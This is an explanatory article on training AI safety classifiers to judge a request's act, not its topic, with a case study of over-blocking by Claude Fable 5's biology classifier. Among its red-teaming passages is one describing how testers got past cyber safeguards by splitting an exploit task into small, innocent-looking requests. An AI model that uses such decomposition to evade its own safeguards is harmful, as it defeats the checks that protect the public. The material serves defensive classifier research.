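# Training safety classifiers on scrambled, masked or paraphrased text so that they judge the act and not the topic

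## How a safety classifier learns topic, and what altering the text can change

A safety classifier is a model that labels an AI system's text inputs or outputs as harmful or harmless. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents use classifiers as a second safeguard against requests that the main model might have answered, such as requests for help with a weapon or a theft. A classifier that is itself a language model is usually called a guard model.

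Safety classifiers often respond to a text's topic (what it is about) when they should respond to its act (what it does or asks for). A student's question about how vaccine makers weaken a virus has the same topic as a request for help making a virus spread faster, but only the second asks for something dangerous. One proposed remedy is to alter the training text, by scrambling its words, masking some of them or paraphrasing the whole text, so that topic no longer predicts the label. Whether this can work depends on how classifiers come to rely on topic and on what each alteration leaves in the text.

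### What goes in and what comes out

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), for example, is an open guard model from Astroware AI that receives a user's request before the main model does. It returns a verdict of safe or unsafe, a policy category such as fraud or offensive cyber, a confidence score for that category, and any further categories that apply. The surrounding application can then block the request, let it through, pass it to a larger model or queue it for a human reviewer.

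Other classifiers score the answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described a pair that Anthropic built, one for inputs and one for outputs. After every token (a word or a piece of a word), the output classifier produces a new estimate of whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once a score passes a threshold. For example, the base version of *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), an output guard that sits behind *HaloGuard 1.0*, flags an answer when a single token scores 0.91 or more, or when three tokens in a row score 0.86 or more. Developers choose these cut-offs based partly on how many interruptions ordinary users will tolerate. The experiments in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) used cut-offs at which the classifiers refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

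A probe, which takes less compute, is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The best probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* resisted attacks almost as well as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), classifiers on the model's activations can pause an answer while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. The security company NeuralTrust also reads the card as describing a fast topic classifier that picks out cyber and biology content for a slower model to judge. Sorting by topic is sensible as a first step like this, but it does damage when no later stage looks at the act.

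### Why topic becomes a shortcut

Developers train a classifier on examples that already carry labels. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, write the procedure as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), z)\big]$$

where $x$ is a text, $z$ its label, $f_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ a penalty for wrong predictions. Training changes $\theta$ until the average penalty is small. Nothing in the formula refers to harm. Any feature that brings the penalty down will serve, and a feature that predicts the label in the training data without defining it is a shortcut.

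In a hypothetical training set of 1,000 texts, half are harmful, and 450 of those concern biology because the people who assembled the set were worried about biology. The 500 harmless texts came from ordinary chat, and only 10 of them concern biology. The rule "biology means harmful" classifies 940 of the 1,000 texts correctly. Only the ten harmless biology texts show that a question about biology can be innocent, and getting all ten wrong lowers a model's accuracy by just one percentage point.

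Li and colleagues express the danger as an inequality. A model will lean on a surface feature $\phi(x)$, such as topic, when

$$I(\phi(x);z) \gg I(\text{intent}(x);z)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Taken literally this is odd. If annotators label texts by intent, then intent settles the label completely, and no surface feature can carry more information about it than that. The inequality makes better sense as a claim about what a model can pick up cheaply. The word "virus" is right there in the text. Working out who wants the virus to do what takes some grasp of the sentence, and if the word alone gets 94% of the answers right, the model gains little from the extra work.

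Some shortcuts arise by chance. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) calculates that a yes-or-no feature unrelated to the label has a $2^{1-n}$ chance of taking the same value in all $n$ harmful examples. With five harmful examples, the chance is 1 in 16, so about sixty of a thousand irrelevant features would have the same value in all five. With twenty, it is about one in half a million. A developer can remove these shortcuts by finding more harmful examples.

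Topic is a harder case, because the clustering comes from the way people collect data. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, modelled this as a kind of rejection. A collector draws texts from a fair pool, in which a given word is equally common under both labels. Whenever the word turns up under the label the collector doesn't expect, the collector throws the text back with probability $r$. Among the texts that contain the word and survive, the share with the expected label is

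$$\frac{1}{2-r}$$

which is one half when $r = 0$, two thirds when $r = 0.5$ and 91% when $r = 0.9$. The size of the collection appears nowhere in the expression. Collecting ten times as much data in the same way only pins down the biased share more exactly. If the people writing a safety dataset rarely think of a harmless question about nerve agents, a million of their examples will tie nerve agents to harm as firmly as a thousand.

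Even a small bias can matter. Gardner and colleagues fed single words to a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The model gave the answer "it follows" 14.7 percentage points more probability for words with the strongest statistical tie to that answer than for words with the weakest. Single-word inputs are unnatural, as the researchers acknowledge, so the figure only roughly indicates what happens in real sentences.

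### Errors, and how rare harm changes their meaning

A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier flags as harmful, and a false negative is a harmful text that it fails to flag. Over-refusal means blocking or refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Often the resemblance is a trigger word, which is so common in harmful training examples that it raises the harm score even in harmless text. The guard model *GLiGuard* (2026) flagged harmless prompts that used "charge", "punish" and "burn it down" figuratively.

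Recent detectors still flag harmless text that sounds dangerous. *SelfGuard* (2026), which detects jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), flagged 40 of 218 harmless inputs that its creators had worded to sound dangerous (18.35%). That was the lowest rate among the detectors compared. Such rates depend on how people judge harm, though, and *GLiGuard* attributes a substantial share of its apparent errors to benchmark labels that are ambiguous or arguably wrong.

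The practical meaning of an error rate depends on how rare harm is. In an invented example, 20,000 of 1,000,000 requests concern biology, and the only harmful requests are 20 of those. A classifier that flags all biology catches all 20 and also flags 19,980 of the 999,980 harmless requests. Its false positive rate is only about 2%, but it blocks every biologist on the system, and about 0.1% of its flags are correct.

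A classifier that catches 18 of the 20 harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless biology requests, about 200, would miss two harmful requests that the cruder rule would have stopped. About 8% of its flags would be right (18 of 218), which is still low, but 99 of every 100 harmless biology requests would get through. The overall false positive rate would fall from 2% to 0.02%, and both figures might look good on a chart of headline rates. Whether the system is usable depends on the rate among harmless biology requests, which would fall from 100% to 1%.

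Real base rates are of a similar size. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with its GPT-5.6 Sol model would violate its harassment policy. Real false positives also cluster by subject. Sharma and colleagues found that their chemical weapons classifiers raised the refusal rate on Anthropic's live traffic by 0.38 percentage points, but blocked 3.4% of 1,000 chemistry conversations sampled from WildChat, in addition to those the main model refused. The false positive rate on harmless chemistry questions was 1.50% for MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26.05% for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

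The researchers attribute the GPQA result to the classifier's limited grasp of technical chemistry, and larger classifiers did make fewer of these errors at the same level of protection. This may well explain most of the result. But a classifier that had learned to treat advanced chemistry as a sign of harm would also have a high error rate on GPQA, and the rates alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

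People use "robustness" for two properties. One is robustness to shift, which means staying accurate on data unlike the training data. Researchers test it by leaving whole datasets out of training, as in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts. In that study, a simple model using a language model's internal features identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Of the 50 features with the most weight in the safety classifier, between 14% and 56% counted as dataset shortcuts, depending on the threshold.

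Robustness to evasion means staying accurate against people trying to avoid detection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that testers ran jailbreak prompts against the main model without its classifiers. In one test, half of the prompts came from an attacker model not used in training. The card also shows that better protection can come with more refusals of harmless requests. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra scored higher for safe responses to severe biology prompts (0.998, up from 0.943) but lower for not over-refusing harmless biology prompts (0.978, down from 0.989).

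Changing the training text can improve one kind of robustness without improving the other. Training a classifier on reworded requests might well help it catch harmful requests that have been reworded, but it could still flag biologists' harmless questions because of their topic.

### One sentence, altered four ways

Suppose annotators have labelled the request "How do I get into my neighbour's car without the key?" as harmful. The label is debatable, because the neighbour may have asked the user to do it. The topic of the request is cars and locks, while the act is asking for help to enter someone else's car.

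Scrambling reorders, drops or replaces words until the text has no meaning. Masking replaces only chosen words with a placeholder. Paraphrasing rewords the text but keeps its meaning. A counterfactual pair is two texts that share a topic and vocabulary but have opposite labels because they differ in the act.

*BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar, 2021) distinguishes changes to a text that preserve its correct label, changes that make a different label correct, and changes so destructive that no label applies. All three occur in the car example.

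| Operation | Resulting text | Topic | Act | Label it should carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | How do I get into my neighbour's car without the key? | cars and locks | entering another person's car | harmful |
| Scrambling | key my without into the do car get neighbour's I how | kept | destroyed | none |
| Masking "car" and "key" | How do I get into my BLANK without the BLANK? (with "neighbour's" left before the first blank) | hidden | kept | the same |
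| Masking "neighbour's" | How do I get into my BLANK car without the key? | kept | destroyed | none |
| Paraphrase | My neighbour's car is locked and I have no key. How can I open it? | kept | kept | the same |
| Counterfactual twin | How do I get into my own car without the key? | kept | changed | the opposite |

Scrambling is a poor way to remove topic, because the scrambled text keeps every word of the original and those words reveal the topic. If a developer leaves the harmful label on it, the only evidence for that label is the vocabulary, so the example trains the classifier to judge by topic, the shortcut that scrambling was supposed to prevent.

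The effect of masking depends on which words it hides. Masking from a list of subject words would leave "neighbour's" in place, because it isn't a subject word. Masking the words that raise the harm score most could easily remove it, along with the only sign that the request concerns someone else's property. The car example also makes masking look more effective than it is, because breaking into something is a recognisable act even when the object is hidden. In "How do I make BLANK at home?", BLANK could be sourdough or a nerve agent. The topic word is part of the act here, so masking it hides what the person is asking to do.

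Paraphrasing leaves topic just as predictive of the label as before. It can weaken shortcuts based on particular phrases, and Sharma and colleagues used paraphrasing and translation to widen the range of wordings in their training data. The counterfactual twin is the only alteration in the table that produces examples labelled harmless with vocabulary about cars and keys. *HaloGuard 1.0* builds such twins across its whole list of harms.

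### When a feature stops being a shortcut

A feature stops predicting the label when it is equally common under both labels. For a topic $t$ the condition is

$$P(t \mid \text{harmful}) = P(t \mid \text{harmless})$$

and by Bayes' rule it follows that $P(\text{harmful} \mid t) = P(\text{harmful})$. Seeing the topic leaves the odds of harm where they were. Gardner and colleagues state the condition for data with as many positive as negative examples, where it becomes $p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$ for every single feature $x_i$.

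To keep topic from predicting the label, each topic must make up the same share of the harmful texts as of the harmless ones. Equal counts for one topic are not enough. In the imaginary training set above, biology made up 90% of the harmful texts and 2% of the harmless ones. Suppose the developer adds 440 harmless biology texts, so that there are 450 harmful and 450 harmless ones. A biology text is now harmful half the time, but a text on any other subject is harmful only 9% of the time (50 of 540), so topic is still a useful predictor. If the developer instead pairs each of the 500 harmful texts with a harmless one on the same subject, and trains on those pairs alone, biology makes up 90% of both the harmful and the harmless texts.

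*Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) counted online comments by whether they were toxic and whether they mentioned an identity, such as a religion or an ethnic group.

| | Toxic | Non-toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions an identity | 33,833 | 192,401 |
| Mentions none | 12,202 | 166,694 |

Identities appear in 73% of the toxic comments and 54% of the non-toxic ones. The study brought both shares to one half by sampling equally from the four combinations of label and identity mention. Balancing only the number of toxic and non-toxic comments would not change the gap. Without repeating any comment, the smallest group limits the sample to 48,808 of about 405,000 comments, leaving the other 88% unused. Adding text avoids discarding comments. *SS-BERT* (2021) describes how an earlier team added non-toxic comments containing identity terms to even out how often the terms occurred under each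 label. Sharma and colleagues did something similar for chemical weapons. When they added successful attacks to the training data, they could add nearly as many harmless questions, such as whether international law bans the weapons.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) objects to applying the condition to every word, because some words are legitimately informative. A group of film reviewers might dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as a negative word. Similarly, a phrase like "without getting caught" does make a request to a safety classifier more suspect. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) adds that balancing single words leaves shortcuts in combinations of words, while balancing every combination would discard meaning too. The condition is therefore best kept for features that a developer has reason to think irrelevant. Subject matter is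 often one of them, with the nerve-agent exception already noted.

The condition also covers any marks the alteration leaves in the text. Suppose a developer masks "car" and "key" in the harmful texts only. The placeholder then appears only in harmful examples, and a classifier can score perfectly by looking for it. Live requests contain no placeholders, so this classifier would allow nearly everything. If the developer masked only the harmless texts, the classifier would flag nearly everything.

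An early design of *HaloGuard 1.0* translated only the harmful side of its training data into other languages. As a result, non-Latin script alone raised the unsafe score, and the classifier flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as unsafe with near certainty. The developers then translated both sides, and applied role-play framings and encodings to both as well. Data can also become one-sided without deliberate alteration. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tested nine guard models from six families and found that the wording of a refusal can lead them to rate an answer as safe. The paper traces this to training answers that came from safety-trained models.

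Counterfactual twins have a subtler form of the same problem. When a set contains both halves of every pair, the words that the edit leaves alone appear equally often under both labels, so any correlation with the label comes from the words it changes. If "neighbour's" always becomes "my own", the classifier can learn to treat "my own" as a sign that a request is harmless, and may well pass a request for help to burn down "my own shop" for the insurance money. Gardner and colleagues advise editors to flip the label only about half the time, whichever words they are changing, so that some edits add "my own" and leave the text harmful. Their proof assumes that edits to different words are independent, which they admit no human editor achieves. They found the expected pattern in two existing sets of edited texts. Among yes-or-no questions, where the median word went with a flipped label 43%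 of the time, almost no word in the edited texts was detectably correlated with either answer. Among film reviews, where every edit flipped the label, words in the edited texts were as strongly correlated with the label as words in the originals.

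## Claude Fable 5: a biology classifier that blocked almost the whole subject

A classifier may also react to topic because its developer wants it to. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, with a classifier that stopped the model from answering most questions about biology and chemistry. Two months later Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier and retrained it, and biology blocks fell by about 85% in the company's own tests.

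### The launch

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It released Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier fires, an older model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback, and the user sees a notice. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the older model at launch was Claude Opus 4.8, which lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

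Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that it was no longer certain this was enough. Well-resourced attackers might want help with dangerous research outside that set, and the models had become better at scientific work. Mythos 5, for example, outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapists need this ability, but it might also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic wanted to release Fable quickly, so it accepted safeguards it knew were too broad and promised to narrow them.

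Also according to the announcement, under 5% of sessions had a fallback. That average covers all users, including the many who only write code, so it could be that low even if the classifier blocked nearly every session about biology.

The loudest complaints on the first day were about a hidden restriction that weakened Fable's answers about building AI models without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reported the anger in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, and Anthropic soon agreed to make the restriction visible. Anthropic had been open about the biology fallbacks from the start, but Andrej Karpathy, who had joined the company the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Dianne Na Penn, its product head, acknowledged that they would stop some benign requests at first. The trade publication pharmaphorum, in *Anthropic puts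 life sciences at heart of new AI model*, listed the rerouting of biology and chemistry questions among the causes of the backlash. By August the over-blocking had become a running joke, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, and users were reporting that harmless requests had stopped sessions in the middle of a task.

### A test with 120 exam questions

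*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an undated study with no named author, measured the false positives described in the complaints. The tester took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, the exam-style test mentioned earlier, and sent them one at a time to Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The prompt asked only for the letter of the right answer. Each block returned an error message about Anthropic's usage policy, so the tester could count blocks without having to interpret responses. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 of the same questions.

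| Subject | Questions Fable 5's classifiers blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Another asked how long muscles take to rebuild phosphocreatine after hard exercise.

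Anonymous work deserves some caution, but this test is simple enough for anyone with access to the same version of the classifier to repeat, and the control run with Opus 4.8 makes it unlikely that the questions or the software caused the errors. The samples are small, so even though all 15 high-school biology questions were blocked, the true rate for such questions could be as low as about 78%. The study emphasizes that high-school biology was blocked more often than virology, but a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if the two subjects had the same block rate. The headline rate of 36% (43 of 120) depends on how many mathematics and philosophy questions the tester chose to include. Among the four subjects with any blocks, the rate was 72%. The test is therefore good evidence that Fable's classifiers blocked most ordinary coursework in the life sciences, but weak evidence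 about which parts they blocked most.

Other testers had trouble knowing which model they were measuring. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Anyone who didn't search the logs could credit Fable with answers Opus had written.

Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked". The anonymous study concludes that the classifier couldn't tell a mention of biology from research biology, but if Anthropic's account is right, blocking the giraffe question was roughly what the company intended. At launch, a query's topic nearly defined its label, so relying on topic wasn't a shortcut. Masking the biology words in the training text would only have made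 the classifier worse at identifying the queries it was meant to block. To change what was blocked, Anthropic had to change which queries the classifier was meant to block.

### Rewriting the rules

The classifier learns from a "constitution", a written set of rules about which content to block and which to allow. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked internal and outside experts to comment. It then created new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still "generally" fired on harmful content and on dual-use research, which could serve good or bad ends. The new version went live on 6 August 2026. Far more questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology now reach Fable 5, and clinicians can get more help from it.

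Suppose Anthropic's tests produced 1,000 biology fallbacks before the change and 150 after it. If the new classifier catches everything the old one rightly caught, at most 150 of the original 1,000 were requests that Anthropic still wants to block. At least 85% of the launch classifier's biology blocks were therefore mistakes under the new rules.

The assumption in that calculation may be wrong. A classifier can block less because it has learned to separate harmless requests from dangerous ones, or because someone has raised the score at which it fires. Raising that score also lets more dangerous requests through. Anthropic's explanation of the update includes a diagram in which the boundary moves towards the dangerous end and a statement that the classifier now detects subtler differences. Running both versions on the same dangerous biology requests and comparing what they miss would distinguish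 these causes. The announcement reports the fall in fallbacks, but its only description of missed harm is the word "generally".

Anthropic's definition of an error also differs from the one used so far. It counts a false positive when the classifier fires on content outside its scope, and the scope includes dual-use research. If a vaccine developer asks how to grow a virus and the classifier blocks the question, Anthropic counts the block as correct, although the request was harmless. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* placed biology among the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. That may well be accurate under this definition, but virologists could still have harmless requests blocked.

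### Where the method came from

Anthropic had published the underlying method in January 2025. Sharma and colleagues started from a constitution in two halves. For chemical weapons, the harmful half included acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The harmless half included listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. A language model trained to be helpful without any safety training wrote requests across all of these categories, and then wrote both harmful and harmless answers to each request. Another model filtered out accidental refusals. (The open guard model HaloGuard 1.0 builds on the same method.)

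This considerably weakens the link between topic and label, because both halves of the constitution are about chemistry, and a harmful and a harmless answer to the same request come close to a counterfactual pair. Some of the link remains, since the halves differ in the chemicals they mention as well as in the act (purifying versus explaining). Restricted chemicals appear mainly in one half, so a classifier could label many examples correctly just by recognising their names. Even so, Sharma and colleagues found that specifying the permitted categories was essential to limiting over-refusal, and Anthropic's August rewrite of the biology rules expanded the permitted half.

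Sharma and colleagues then augmented the data. They translated and paraphrased the texts, varied the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model), wrapped requests in known jailbreaks, and combined these changes. They also gave a model descriptions of known jailbreaks and had it generate new attacks, some spread over several turns of conversation. All of this makes the classifier harder to evade, but no less likely to flag harmless text on the same topic. To keep false positives down, they relied on the harmless half of the constitution and on extra pools of harmless text collected from contractors, not users.

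Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of the classifiers, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak (one technique that works on nearly all forbidden questions) and setting ten questions as targets. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours, but this version was impractical because it refused far more harmless requests than later versions did. The improved version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that the researchers had kept out of training, compared with 14% for the main model alone, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The refusal figures in the first section, low on live traffic and high on graduate-level science questions, are for this improved version.

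The way the output classifier learns may add to its interest in topic. Its training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

where $y$ is the label of the whole answer, $t_{1:T'}$ is its first $T'$ tokens, $p$ is the classifier's estimate that the whole answer is harmful, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ penalises wrong estimates. The first term, with weight $\lambda$, keeps up the model's ordinary skill at predicting the next token. Because of the sum, the classifier has to guess the final label from every opening fragment. Five words into an answer about a toxin, the subject may be all that it has to go on, and if most training answers about that toxin are harmful, a high score is the right guess. A high enough score ends the answer before the rest can correct the impression. This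 is an inference from the formula and not a measured effect, but it suggests that harmless answers about dangerous subjects are especially valuable in the training data of a classifier that scores answers as they appear.

### Reading the question and the answer together

A classifier that is given only the answer is easy to fool with code words. If a user and a model use "soup" to mean a certain poison, then "simmer the soup and strain it twice" looks like a cooking instruction. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the 2026 successor, therefore replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which first assesses the request alone and then keeps assessing the answer in the context of the request. The researchers found that their existing input classifiers could do this without special training.

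In principle, the change should also help to separate act from topic. Someone who asks "Which garden plants are most poisonous?" could be a parent or could be planning to poison someone. An answer that lists plants to keep away from toddlers is harmless whoever asked, but one that explains how to disguise the taste is not. An exchange classifier can take the answer into account, unlike a classifier that is given only the question. However, it still scores the question first, so if the topic alone triggers it, the question is blocked before there is an answer that might show the exchange to be harmless.

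*Constitutional Classifiers++* argues that exchange classifiers are harder to evade, and it tests this by having people attack both the new design and the old one. A test of whether exchange classifiers are also better at judging the act instead of the topic would run both designs on harmless and harmful exchanges about the same subjects, then compare their false positives at an equal rate of missed harm. Without such a test, the claim that they judge the act better is plausible but unproven.

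Fable's cybersecurity safeguards filter by topic first and judge the act in a second stage. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, a probe reads the model's activations on all traffic and sends whatever looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model. The verdicts of the probe and the second model together determine whether the conversation is blocked. This may partly explain why none of the 15 computer security questions in the anonymous test was blocked. Those questions were about knowledge, though, and programmers doing defensive work ran into more blocks. Fable 5.1 blocks far fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5 did, but still more than Anthropic's Opus 5.

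### When blocking a subject makes sense

Suppose a request has probability $p$ of being harmful, given everything that its text reveals. Letting a harmful request through costs $C$, and blocking a harmless one costs $B$. Blocking is then the better choice when

$$pC > (1-p)B, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \frac{C}{B} > \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

In the first section's invented example, 20 of 20,000 biology requests were harmful, so $p$ is 0.001 for a request known only to be about biology. Blocking them all makes sense if a missed harm is more than 999 times as bad as a needless block. The ratio is surely larger than that if the missed harm is a step towards an epidemic and the needless block annoys a student.

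A good classifier improves on this by sorting requests into groups with higher and lower $p$. But it can only sort by what is in the text, and in biology honest and dishonest people may write the same thing. Anthropic points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. It adds that skilled attackers know how to present a dangerous task as ordinary research.

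Evidence from cybersecurity supports that last point. A testing company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to get working exploits out of Fable 5.1 with the safeguards on. When the testers stated their aim, the safeguards blocked them. In ten sessions they instead split the task into small requests that each looked defensive or educational, such as fixing a bug or explaining a class of vulnerability, and didn't show Fable 5.1 the target or the overall objective. Six of these sessions led nowhere, and in the other four the testers reached an exploit only with the help of a second, weaker model. The safeguards therefore held in the sense that Fable 5.1 alone didn't get the testers to an exploit in these sessions. But a classifier that judged each request by its apparent purpose would have had no grounds to block any of them, while a block on the whole subject would have stopped them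 all.

The weak point in the argument is $C$, which should count only the extra harm that this particular answer makes possible. For the giraffe question, that harm is zero even if the person asking runs a weapons laboratory. The formula can therefore justify a block on molecular design but not on high-school biology. Anthropic defended the wider block mostly by saying that a precise classifier wasn't ready and that waiting for one would have delayed Fable for everybody by weeks or months. That seems a fair trade for the programmers who got the model early, but a poor one for biology teachers.

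The purpose of a request is sometimes clear. Without its extra safeguards, Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects in Anthropic's tests, which covered 16 policy areas and seven languages. Those requests were clearly appropriate to answer, so the result doesn't show how well the model would judge hard cases in virology. But it does show that a language model can read about a sensitive subject without treating the subject as a sign of harm. Most of the questions whose blocking annoyed Fable's users in June were similarly easy to judge.

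With the fallback, a blocked user still gets an answer from a capable model, so $B$ is smaller than it would be with a refusal. But the fallback prevents harm only to the extent that the weaker model is less useful to an attacker, and by August the model answering biology requests was Opus 5, which is stronger than Opus 4.8. On a test of virology questions with images, where human experts average about 0.22, Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Opus 5 scored 0.55. On an older version of the same test, Opus 5 was slightly ahead. These scores don't make the fallback pointless, because Opus 5 has its own safeguards and exam questions are weak evidence of how much a model would help with a long laboratory project. They do suggest that there is less reason to switch users to the other model when the gap between the two is smaller.

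The classifiers check everything that the model reads, including files and search results, so text that someone else wrote can set off a block. The conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back. The consultancy IntuitionLabs (2026) advises scientists to record every fallback and the exact model behind each result, and to repeat important analyses. Anthropic may also lose customers. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios for *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. The former Anthropic researcher Behnam Neyshabur argued in June that keeping such capabilities in few hands slows science. He was objecting to the limits on AI research, but the argument applies at least as well to drug discovery.

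### What stayed blocked, and for whom

After the August update, Fable 5 still routed most dual-use biology requests to Opus 5, including those on virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic advised against using Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development.

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, did not change the biology safeguards. Anthropic judged that the underlying model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of biological or chemical weapon, but restricted dual-use research anyway as a precaution. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the 85% as a fall in blocks on benign questions about elementary biology and medicine, which is a narrower claim than a fall in all biology fallbacks. Axios reported the figure as part of the September release, although the change was made in August.

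The larger change in 5.1 was in cybersecurity, where Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, partly because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The safeguards still block the same search in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which software usually ships. Anthropic reasons that defenders normally have the source code and attackers often don't, so the safeguards use the type of file as a proxy for the user's purpose. Anthropic concedes that this will fail defenders who have to examine a program without its source.

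Anthropic offers verified access to people whom these rules shut out. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved researchers Mythos 5.1 with safeguards that allow professional research and development, and a parallel Cyber Verification Program gives security professionals certain models with looser cyber safeguards. Vetting lowers $p$ in the formula by using information that no classifier could find in the request, such as where a person works and what they work on. If vetting cut the share of harmful requests from one in a thousand to one in a million, a missed harm would have to be about a million times as bad as a needless block before blocking made sense. Vetting therefore helps where better text classification can't, when a vaccine developer and an attacker send the same words.

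It also helps only the people who get in. In September the life sciences programme had just enrolled its first participants, in partnership with the US government, and Mythos 5.1 was open only to a set of US organisations. A student or an independent researcher may have no institution to vouch for them, and an approved account can be stolen or misused. Everyone outside the programmes still depends on how the classifier judges their text. Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, kept this arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, in most applications requests that trigger the biology safeguards go to Opus 5 and those that trigger the cyber safeguards go to Opus 4.8, while professionals can apply for verification.

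## Probes for harmful prompts: replacing the harm and keeping the sentence

Anthropic wanted its first Fable 5 classifier to react to biology, but classifiers also pick up unintended cues, which aren't always about the topic. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes that use a language model's activations to detect harmful prompts. They found that the probes depended heavily on a sentence's grammatical frame and stock phrasing, not only on its subject. When GPT-4o turned prompts like "How to make a bomb" into harmless ones like "How to make a bread", the probes still flagged most of the harmless versions.

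### Building a probe from the last token

A language model's activations consist of one list of numbers for each token at each layer. For a prompt $p$ with $T$ tokens, in a model with $L$ layers, Wang and colleagues kept only the list for the last token at the last layer:

$$\mathbf{r} = h_T^L(p)$$

Each token's numbers depend on all the tokens before it, so the last token's numbers can carry information about the whole prompt. The researchers then trained a support vector machine on these lists of numbers. This simple classifier looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes. In its linear form, it flags a prompt when $w \cdot \mathbf{r} + b > 0$, and training sets only $w$ and $b$. The language model doesn't change.

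The harmful prompts came from seven public datasets, including AdvBench, HarmBench, BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions. The harmless ones came from two collections of instructions, Alpaca and Dolly, and two collections of factual questions. The researchers took at most 500 prompts from each dataset and used Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

A probe trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset therefore had at most 800 training examples, after the researchers set aside a fifth of the data for testing. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, $\mathbf{r}$ contains 4,096 numbers for each prompt. When each prompt has more numbers than there are training prompts, a flat boundary can almost always separate those prompts perfectly, whatever the labels mean. So a perfect fit is no evidence that the probe has found harm rather than some other difference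 between the two datasets.

### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Accuracy was above 98% for every model on new prompts from the same two datasets. The researchers then trained probes on Alpaca plus either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on datasets not used in training. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy there is the share of prompts that the probe flags as harmful. It was below 30% in 23 of 28 combinations of model, training set and test set, and the best result was 43.4%. One probe flagged none of the HarmBench prompts. Accuracy on Dolly's harmless instructions was between 79% and 95%.

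Form may explain this failure better than topic does, at least for the probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions. These datasets overlap a good deal in subject, so a probe that had learned "weapons and crime mean harmful" should have caught more. But ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe that had only learned to tell questions from instructions would classify most of AdvBench as harmless, and these probes caught between 0.4% and 15.2% of it. This is an inference from how the datasets are worded, which Wang and colleagues didn't test directly.

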